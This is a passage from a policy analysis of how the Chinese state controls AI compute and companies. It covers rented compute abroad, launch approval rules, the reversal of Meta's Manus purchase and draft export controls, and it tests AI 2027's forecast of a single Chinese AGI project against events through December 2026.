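Some buyers also don't need Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk counts about 470,000 chips from Alibaba's chip division and about 200,000 from Baidu's. These chips are much weaker than Huawei's and together amount to less than 100,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026, nine Chinese AI chips from Huawei, Alibaba and others passed a government security review, which allows sensitive industries to use them. If the state had wanted Huawei to equip a single national project, it would have had little reason to approve so many alternatives.

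### Rented compute abroad

Chinese companies began renting computers overseas in large numbers after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. ByteDance uses a large cluster that the American company Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia, and Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Distance doesn't seem to be a great obstacle to training models on these machines from China, because the chips in a training run mainly need to communicate with each other, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train their leading models in the region. ChinaTalk, however, doubted that anyone in China could use the machines for large training runs from so far away.

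An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. ChinaTalk's figure is close to this. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented supply to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

That projection is now out of date because a new American rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers outside the United States now need a license to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Anyone who wants to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil also needs a license, with some exceptions for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce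 Department agency that issued the rule, says it wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around its limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026).

Chinese companies felt the effect within days. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might build fewer data centers than planned. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance.

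In *AI 2027*, the American government has to launch cyberattacks to slow the Chinese project down. The real American government could interfere with about a third of Chinese companies' compute by changing its licensing rules. No Chinese official had comparable power over that compute. Beijing could tell ByteDance to stop renting in Johor, but it could not make Oracle hand over the chips.

### Landlords and tenants

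The loss of rented compute will affect some developers more than others. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, an investment bank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centers at home. Moonshot and MiniMax have no comparable capacity and would have to rent from their rivals. Alibaba and Tencent already compete with both startups and own shares in them, and could soon rent them compute as well. That would concentrate Chinese AI somewhat around three or four private companies.

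DeepSeek is trying to own its computing power rather than rent it. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new 950DT chips at its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the order equals roughly 80,000 H100s, about as much computing power as Horinger has now. One private founder would control all of it. DeepSeek plans to use the chips to answer users' requests, not to train models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the order could take a while to fill.

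For now, private companies control most of the compute that China's leading developers use, and foreigners own a large part of what those companies rent. The state controls the telecom companies' data centers and many local computing centers, and it strongly influences what comes into the country. The state's share will probably grow if the national network goes ahead on schedule and the American rule stays in place, because a startup that can't rent in Malaysia and doesn't want to rent from Alibaba will have few providers to choose from besides China Mobile and China Telecom.

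A state-owned company that rents computing power to many customers is still very different from a single AI developer. China Mobile earns money by renting to anyone who pays, and the network's planners want it to serve the whole economy. But China Mobile has a reason to favor DeepSeek, because it is also an investor in the company. If China Mobile began turning Moonshot away to make room for DeepSeek, the network would start to work like the collective in *AI 2027*, even if all the chips stayed where they are.

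## How the Party steers companies it does not own

In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary orders the companies to merge, and they obey. In reality, Chinese officials rarely give an order that broad. When they want something from a private AI company, they use a power that belongs to a particular agency and covers only certain decisions. One agency can keep a chatbot off the market and another can stop a company from selling itself to an American buyer, but neither decides what the company trains next.

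### Approval before launch

A company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public in mainland China. This rule comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, traces the requirement to a registry for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos or products a user sees.

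The company first tests its own model. Under a technical standard from 2024, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable ones. Officials then run their own checks, and the company can't launch the model unless the results satisfy them. Baidu, for example, showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August.

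Companies had some influence over the rule. The first draft, in April 2023, required all training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the agencies softened the final version. Registrations then rose from 64 services in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

The measures exempt anyone who develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek could therefore train a new model and let its own researchers use it for months before registering it. The most dangerous systems in *AI 2027* are models that a company uses internally to speed up its research, and the measures would not cover them.

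### Content rules

The Cyberspace Administration also regulates what services show their users, and it can demand corrections or suspend a service. Since March 2022, companies with recommendation algorithms have had to promote "positive energy" and let users turn off personalization. Since September 2025, AI services have had to label what they generate with a visible notice and in the file's metadata.

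Singer and Sheehan consider "positive energy" too vague to enforce. They also suggest that officials have been fairly relaxed about chatbots because a forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches only one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

Content rules affect training a little, because developers must filter their data and teach their models to avoid certain answers. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. But a model of any ability can meet these rules, so they do not limit how powerful a model may become.

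### Party organizations and golden shares

Party rules call for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to let it operate. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, its formal job is to see that the company follows the law and Party policy, and it cannot overrule the founder.

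A private company's Party committee can still matter when the company is in trouble. In April 2018, after regulators closed a ByteDance joke app, Zhang Yiming publicly apologized and promised to strengthen Party work and hire thousands more content reviewers. The regulators pressured the company, and the committee gave Zhang a way to show that he had understood. Outsiders know very little about what such committees say about research.

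A golden share is a small state stake that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In April 2021, a state-linked company bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received one of its three board seats. The subsidiary holds licenses for ByteDance's Chinese apps, so the seat gives the state an inside view of how ByteDance handles news and video. ByteDance's parent company, in the Cayman Islands, has a separate board.

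A golden share could give its holder influence over AI training if the subsidiary in which it is held did the training and the share's rights covered the research budget. The known examples seem to mainly concern media. The national AI fund's 0.39 percent stake in DeepSeek is even smaller than a typical golden share, and reports of the deal mention no veto.

### Chips and researchers

Officials steer companies toward Chinese chips with purchasing mandates, tax breaks and, for state-linked cloud companies, informal guidance to move away from Nvidia, according to *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026). Informal guidance usually means an official calls a company in and tells it what the government would prefer. The official doesn't have to put anything in writing, and the company then has no document to challenge.

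This guidance also applies to private companies. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The import licenses for Nvidia's H200 give officials more control than guidance does, because companies cannot use chips that customs officers stop at the border.

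Official guidance on chips affects training directly, though companies don't always follow it. According to another Financial Times report, from August 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for answering users' requests. Officials evidently preferred a late model trained on American chips to no model.

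Chinese authorities have reportedly restricted travel by AI staff at private companies. Singer and Sheehan cite reports from early 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, also screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. By May 2026, top AI staff at private firms including Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

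These limits make it harder for researchers to take jobs in California or tell foreign colleagues too much, but they don't determine which Chinese company a researcher works for. In ChinaTalk's closed path, researchers hand over their passports when the state takes control of Z.ai's best model. Researchers at DeepSeek reportedly handed over theirs without a state takeover.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

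The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce jointly review foreign investments that might affect national security. A foreign buyer must file before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026) describes three review stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, the last of which can be extended. An investor with less than half the shares can still count as having control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

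Officials can approve a deal, approve it with conditions, or prohibit it. If the deal has already gone through, they can order the parties to reverse it. Their decision is final and cannot be appealed in court.

The best-known use of this power involved Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. Engineers at a Beijing company built the early version. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, the business set up a Singapore company around 2023, released Manus in March 2025, raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in the middle of the year. On December 29, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

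Manus was formally a Singaporean company when Meta bought it, but on January 8, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. The NDRC began a security review the same month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

In March, officials called Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that they could no longer leave the country. In the Wall Street Journal's account, which Chambers follows, officials only advised them to stay, though such advice may have restricted them almost as much as a ban. The Ministry of Commerce said it was not aware of the matter.

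Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the April 27 order in one sentence, which prohibited the purchase and required the parties to revoke it. The NDRC's statement did not name Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* noted. The deal had closed four months earlier, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). MLex's *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) described it as apparently the first disclosed case of officials both blocking a deal and having it unwound since the current rules took effect in 2021.

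Officials gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to reconstruct them. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. Chambers infers that officials saw Manus as the same Chinese project even after it moved, which would explain why the decision referred to the "Manus project" and not to the Singapore company. Zhou suspects they worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff, and disliked the attempt to escape review by moving.

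Marina Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, gives a more specific explanation, writing that officials reportedly classed some of Manus's language functions as technology that needed export approval. This is hard to confirm. According to Chambers, the relevant entry in China's export catalogue covered only tools designed for Chinese and the country's minority languages, and officials never publicly found that it applied.

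Meta complied with the order. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the start of June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data and told employees in a memo to move their Manus projects to other systems. The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a $2 billion buyback plan involving Tencent and two other early investors. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

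In August Manus warned customers that some of them might lose data in its separation from Meta, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September Manus was operating independently under its original founders.

Beijing had no authority over Meta's board or Singapore's company register, but the founders were in China. Meta also earned about $18 billion in 2024 from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad. Either fact could have encouraged Meta to cooperate.

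Once the sale was off, officials left the founders to find new money. There are no reports that the government bought Manus or moved its engineers to DeepSeek. A government assembling a national AGI team would have had a good opportunity to do so, because Manus had talented engineers, no owner and two founders already in Beijing.

The order also affected companies that had no deal to cancel. In *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, presented the order as no bar to working abroad. Marina Zhang, however, reads it as a message to entrepreneurs that they can no longer freely combine Chinese talent with American capital. The private instructions about American investors given to Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun the same month support her reading.

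### Controls on models that leave the country

In the summer of 2026, officials turned from the companies' owners to the models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One of the article's sources said officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense.

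On October 16, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of export controls. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

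EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft controls would apply to transfers of a model's weights but not to use of the model as a service. A customer in Brazil who uses DeepSeek through its website never receives the weights, and DeepSeek can close the account. If the customer downloads the weights, nobody can take them back.

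Some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft appeared. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Officials can't have examined the models very thoroughly in that time unless they had started earlier. For now, registration seems to let officials track open releases without stopping many. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also became public while the draft was pending.

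### Which powers reach training

Most proposals for limits on AI would restrict training, because a dangerous model can do harm, or escape, before anyone releases it. Few existing powers apply that early.

| Power | Who uses it | What it can compel | Does it reach training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Tests and changes, or no public launch | Only for models the company plans to offer to the public |
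| Content rules | Cyberspace Administration | Filters and labels | Slightly, through the choice of data |
| Party organizations | The Party | Meetings, study and reporting inside the company | Possibly, through informal pressure |
| Golden shares | State-linked investors | Whatever the share's rights allow | Only if those rights cover research |
| Chip guidance and import licenses | NDRC, Cyberspace Administration and others | Use of some chips and not others | Yes, through the hardware |
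| Travel limits | Several agencies | Permission before going abroad | They restrict researchers' movements but not their work |
| Foreign investment review | NDRC and Ministry of Commerce | Cancellation or reversal of a deal | No |
| Technology export controls | Ministries of commerce and science | Registration, a license or a ban on transfer | No, if the model stays in China |

China's chip controls come closest to a limit on training, but officials use them to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and have not capped the compute for a training run. The country's new five-year plan might give officials another way to limit training. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains that the plan strengthens central control over where data centers are built. An agency that can refuse a site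 can prevent some very large training runs.

Since December 2023, Chinese rules have also required ethics committees to review some sensitive research in advance, including work on algorithms that could sway public opinion. Most of these committees belong to the company or university that wants to do the research, although outside experts recheck the riskiest projects. Such reviews would be a weak way to enforce an international limit, but they show that Chinese regulators accept checking research before it starts.

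### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing's control over AI follows a cycle. Leaders loosen the rules when they think China is behind, so that companies can catch up, and tighten them again when they feel strong. The economy usually reinforces this cycle, because a government worried about jobs is reluctant to burden its companies.

| Period | How Beijing saw its position | What it did |
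|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but with a growing economy | Subsidized AI and wrote few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong in fields such as facial recognition | Cracked down on technology companies and regulated algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softened its rules on generative AI |
| From early 2025 | Strong after DeepSeek's R1, but still with a weak economy | Began to tighten in some areas |

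The study, published in July 2025, forecast that confidence would encourage more control, but warned that the weak economy made the next turn unusually hard to predict. The months since then are a fair test of that forecast.

Much of what followed fits the cycle. The Manus order, the extension of travel limits to more private firms, the pressure on American investment and the draft export controls all came in 2026, when Chinese models were close to the best American ones. Someone who used the cycle in mid-2025 to predict more control would have been right.

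But they might have been wrong about the kind of control. In the earlier crackdown, officials fined Alibaba and tried to reduce the power of large companies inside China. Most of the new measures in 2026 are meant to keep people, ownership and technology in the country. Companies can still train what they like at home, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners in state-funded projects.

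It is also unclear that Beijing felt strong. Potkin's sources described officials as deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which they feared Washington might use against China. The leaders could easily have been proud of DeepSeek and frightened of Mythos at the same time. That makes the cycle hard to test, because an observer can attribute any tightening to pride and any loosening to fear. The theory also rests on only four periods.

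The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang offers a simpler explanation in the DigiChina collection. Chinese regulators often let a technology develop and then intervene quickly when a concrete problem appears, which the five-year plan calls "trigger-based regulation." The Manus case fits this well, because officials had been able to unwind foreign purchases since 2021 and used that power on an AI company when Manus, a prominent one, was sold to Meta. On this account, a serious AI accident would do more to bring about strict rules than another success like R1.

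### Managed pluralism

In September 2026, Yu described the arrangement as "managed pluralism." She started from an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage includes power stations, data centers, a protected market for Chinese chips, and universities that train engineers. Provinces and cities also provide some of these. Companies then compete with one another.

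*China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues comparing China with the United States, counts 15 Chinese organizations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with 4 American ones. The count leaves out American companies that keep their largest models private, so it is weak evidence of which country is ahead. But it shows that large models come from many organizations in China. Jernite and colleagues argue that Chinese policy assumes many viable competitors and uses competition law to keep any one company from dominating.

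Yu's account and the Carnegie cycle can both be right. The cycle is about how strict officials are from year to year, while Yu describes a structure that has lasted through strict and lenient years. Someone who knew only the cycle might see a merger into a single state project as the next step after the controls of 2026. On Yu's account, that merger would break with officials' approach so far, since they would be ending a competition they had spent years and a great deal of money setting up.

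The word "managed" may overstate officials' role. China has many AI companies partly because cities wanted local champions and because Alibaba and Tencent could pay for their own research, neither of which required a plan from Beijing. If the pluralism is partly an accident, the leaders may be less attached to it than the slogan suggests.

### Whether control without ownership is enough

One reading of this evidence is that the Party doesn't need to own AI companies because it can already make them do what it wants. Manus is the best example. Officials reversed a completed sale between two companies registered abroad without owning a share, and nobody could appeal. Webster has no doubt that the government could also stop companies from releasing model weights, "whether through legal or other means." The "other means" matter because a founder who lives in China has to consider what officials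 might do next as well as what the law permits today.

The other reading is that companies keep real discretion over what matters most in AI development. They choose what to research and whether to publish their models' weights. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips when Huawei's didn't work, and nothing suggests that officials punished it. Moonshot and Z.ai still publish their weights, while Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina collection that the five-year plan leaves a company such as Alibaba free to keep more of its models closed.

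Officials restrict where top researchers can travel and reportedly protected DeepSeek from headhunters, which limited its rivals' freedom to recruit. But there are no reports of officials assigning researchers to companies, as the project in *AI 2027* eventually does.

Companies may have some of this discretion only because Beijing allows it. Webster thinks Beijing has tolerated open releases because they spread Chinese technology abroad and help startups attract money and staff. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, since running the best ones takes expensive hardware and the government watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks are a more likely reason for Beijing to change its mind. Two months after he wrote that, the draft export controls singled out malicious code.

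Companies seem to have the most room when they and the government want the same result but disagree about how to reach it. The best evidence of independence would be a company getting something other than what officials clearly wanted. Baidu's lobbying in 2023 and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia both qualify, but each company could argue that its way was better for Chinese AI. Manus could not easily argue that about a sale to Meta, and it did not get its way.

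These powers are also better at stopping things than at making them happen. An official can refuse a license, a trip or a takeover with one decision. Merging the AI companies would require rival researchers to share their best ideas and work hard on one another's projects, and a regulator can't make them do that by withholding approval. A limit on training would need only the power to stop things, provided that officials knew when a company was breaking it. Officials easily found out about Manus's sale because the company announced it on its own website, but a company that secretly trained a forbidden model would be much harder to catch.

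## How to judge whether Beijing is building a single AGI project

*AI 2027* dates China's turn toward a single AGI project to mid-2026, so a reader in December 2026 can check how much of it has happened. The passage, which Manuel reposted in full, makes five predictions. Each needs a separate score, because a government could fulfill any one without the others.

| Prediction | In the story by December 2026 | In reality by December 2026 | Score |
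|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership priority | The General Secretary "commits fully" to a big AI push | Xi gives AI more attention, but mainly wants the whole economy to use it | Partly met |
| Forced sharing between firms | Companies have to share information, and are moving toward pooling their algorithms, data and compute | Companies publish much of their work by choice | Not met |
| Merger of staff | Under way, to finish by mid-2027 | Rival teams still release competing models | Not met, but not fully due |
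| One dominant site | The CDZ has power for the world's largest cluster | At least three sites are of similar size | Not met |
| Diversion of new chips | Over 80 percent go to the CDZ | Many companies buy them | Not met |

### The evidence behind the scores

Xi was already calling AI strategically important in 2018, so his attention alone doesn't support the forecast in *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. The relevant evidence is how much has changed since then. At the World AI Conference that July, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plans. A year later Xi gave the keynote himself, according to Xinhua's *Xi delivers keynote speech at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The five-year plan of March 2026 also contains a short promise to explore paths to "general artificial intelligence".

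The Politburo, the Party's two dozen top leaders, discussed AI on July 30 at a meeting that also dealt with consumer demand. Jiemian News' *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026) reported that the Politburo called for deeper work on AI Plus, a program to spread AI through the economy. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary gives up his dream of concentrating on physical goods, but China's real leaders seem to want AI largely because it will help make those goods.

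Chinese developers learn a great deal from one another, mostly because they publish their research. For example, Chan told Congress that Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's method for reducing the computing and memory that a model needs for long texts. DeepSeek had described the method in a public paper, which its American competitors could also read.

State media have also promoted cooperation between chipmakers and model developers. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that when SenseTime released a model on November 17, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day. Such cooperation doesn't require SenseTime to tell DeepSeek how it trains its models. But officials could order companies to exchange secrets without outsiders hearing of it, so this score is the least certain of the five.

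The staff merger does not have to be complete until mid-2027, but it should have begun by now. In June 2026, when it might have started, *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) described brutal competition between Chinese AI companies. On December 6, MiniMax presented its own new model, M4. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 50 points out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

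A favored project could leave MiniMax short of chips, so Yan's complaint could be a sign of one. But DeepSeek, the most obvious favorite, has reportedly been waiting for Huawei's newest chips too. Huawei has spread its chips among many buyers, as Beijing did with the Nvidia chips it let in. Big technology companies were also buying more of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly instead of through middlemen, according to a June report summarized in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

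The forecast was more accurate about the lag that sets off the merger. In the story, China is about six months behind in mid-2026. In April, Chan put the real gap at several months or more, and in late November Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. So Beijing has faced roughly the pressure the AI Futures Project expected, but has so far responded differently. It might still centralize, particularly if the gap keeps growing.

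### The case that a state drive exists

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks many Western observers have underestimated Beijing's ambitions. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that AGI is a top priority in an increasingly centralized system of technology planning, which officials call the "new national system". The state builds computing centers, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn the results into products on a large scale.

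He traces the goal through official documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed theory for general AI among its research topics. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the uncharted parts of the field, and in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1, he told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Local governments were more explicit. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui and Inner Mongolia held AGI competitions, and some Anhui winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they moved their projects there.

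Johnson's best example of a state AGI project is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed its founding in 2020, and its partners include Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its director, Zhu Songchun, previously taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. He doubts that training models on ever more text will be enough to produce general intelligence. His approach, "small data, big tasks", gives an AI goals and values and has it learn by acting in real or simulated surroundings.

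Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found this approach in use in Wuhan. Their paper, *Wuhan's AI Development*, describes two programs in one development zone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei are putting AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. An institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand in for millions of people.

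City officials could use the simulator to predict how crowds move or to test a policy before adopting it. Its builders also hope that the AI will become more general as it learns from this activity, and that the system will spread to other cities. China's main science funding body included work on such simulations in its 2025 guide to AGI research, so the state is paying people to pursue AGI.

The amounts of computing power are small, however. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops in September 2024, equivalent to roughly 400 H100s if the figure is for the usual 16-bit calculations. Planners expected the whole city to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025, a little over a third of what Huawei has at Horinger. The AGI researchers also shared the center with about 300 companies.

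Hannas and colleagues would reply that Wuhan matters because it offers a route to AGI that needs less computing power. They could be right, but the institutes in Wuhan belong to what they describe as China's two largest state-funded groups in AGI research, one around the Academy of Sciences and one around BIGAI and the universities, so even the Chinese AGI research that the state clearly funds isn't a single project.

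Johnson also infers more from some of the documents than they state. He treats Xi's 2018 speech as presupposing AGI, although Xi didn't use the term. According to one of Johnson's footnotes, the 2025 Politburo session called for a system of innovation "led by enterprises", which fits poorly with a state takeover. He predicted more detailed official targets for computing power and model capabilities. The planned 2 trillion yuan computing network fits the prediction about computing power, but the five-year plan's promise to let leading companies choose more of their own technical methods fits the one about capabilities less well.

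### The case against

In 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that in the spring of 2023 the Politburo called for developing AGI. The Skeptic replies that a *People's Daily* article a couple of months later explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. The Skeptic adds that the industry ministry then invited proposals for AGI projects with data centers of just 1,024 chips, in a funding round that also covered the metaverse.

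The Believer also cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years. The Skeptic answers that the money must also cover robots, new materials and biological manufacturing, and that state banks dislike risky research. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, especially on government policy, but would reconsider if the government or major investors began concentrating resources and talking differently about AGI.

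Some of the Skeptic's evidence is now out of date. He noted that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, and Horinger has since passed that number. He also thought investors lacked the conviction to bet heavily on AGI. Jiang reported that in May 2026 Liang Wenfeng repeatedly told prospective investors in DeepSeek that AGI was still his aim. DeepSeek then completed two large funding rounds. The Believer was right that enthusiasm would grow, but the money went to a private company, most of it came from private investors, and Liang kept control.

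The AI Plus program is the strongest evidence about what officials want. In August 2025 the State Council published detailed instructions for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Chan cites it to support his view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He thinks they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, somewhat like electricity, and care most about making models cheaper, getting people to use them and putting them into cars and robots. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the 2026 five-year plan in much the same way.

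Johnson interprets AI Plus as an AGI policy because selling and using AI helps pay for frontier research, and AI agents require strong models. But the program could advance AGI without being intended to. A government that only wanted productive factories would have written much the same program.

Chan does see a Manhattan Project in China's chip industry. After American export controls cut off Chinese companies, Beijing set out to build nearly the whole supply chain at home. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and toolmakers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that Chinese companies can't buy. So the Chinese government can organize rivals around one company when it wants to. With chips, it had a well-defined product to copy and an obvious reason to copy it, because foreigners had stopped selling it.

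Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a similar case in a 2025 opinion article for The Wire China. They found no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. The five-year plan, which appeared after their article, slightly weakens that last point.

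### Where the two sides actually disagree

Much of the argument is about how to translate 通用人工智能. The phrase can mean AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can write poems and check invoices. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes the plan's promise to explore 通用人工智能 as the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. But Johnson quotes the same phrase from the State Council's 2017 plan. He then writes that policy in those years avoided the term, which seems to contradict the quotation.

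The online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* shows that a reader can attach great importance to a brief mention of AGI. One participant found it concerning that the plan mentioned AGI at all, even in less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. Another replied that the phrase had been in Chinese plans for years and that "general-purpose" was the better translation.

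In the plan, China's leaders promise to "explore" general AI, but they call for "extraordinary measures" to make the country self-reliant in technology. The word "explore" may be more informative than the mention of general AI. Trivium China suggests that the leaders doubt the current methods are the only way to more general AI, or don't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

Company founders use the term loosely too. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of a visit to the 2026 World AI Conference, says that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That is fairly close to the usual American definition, but without the belief that everything depends on reaching AGI first. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines a large Chinese online guide with AGI in its name. The guide profiles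 26 AI leaders with a quotation from each, and only two of the quotations are about AGI.

People also mean different things by "project". Johnson means a system of plans, subsidies and standards within which many organizations work. Yu could accept most of Johnson's facts and still call that system managed pluralism. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were looking for one giant investment. The single state project in *AI 2027* goes further still, absorbing the leading developers along with their staff and compute. Johnson's evidence doesn't show that China has a project of that kind, and he doesn't claim that it does.

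In *Topology of "China AI"*, an interview with the writer Afra, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company divides Chinese AI into seven overlapping circles. They include universities, big companies, state-supported institutes and startups, with DeepSeek in a circle by itself. He says the circles are diverse but coordinate poorly, and that the government's role is to tell everyone to stop competing individually and agree on a direction for the next year. He is only one source, but Johnson and Chan could both accept his description.

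The remaining disagreement is factual. Johnson believes the top leaders want AGI itself, and Chan believes they don't. Outsiders can't observe what the leaders want, so both infer it from documents and spending. Johnson and Chan might also predict different choices in a chip shortage, since leaders who wanted AGI above all would give chips to a huge training run before hospitals and factories. So far Beijing has planned a shared computing network and turned away most of the Nvidia chips on offer, which supports Chan's view.

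### What Chinese coverage of AI 2027 can show

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* looked for official thinking in how Chinese media treated *AI 2027*. The study searched news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, with some help from an AI research tool. It analyzed nine items, mostly from April 4 to 7, 2025: one mainstream article, one forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

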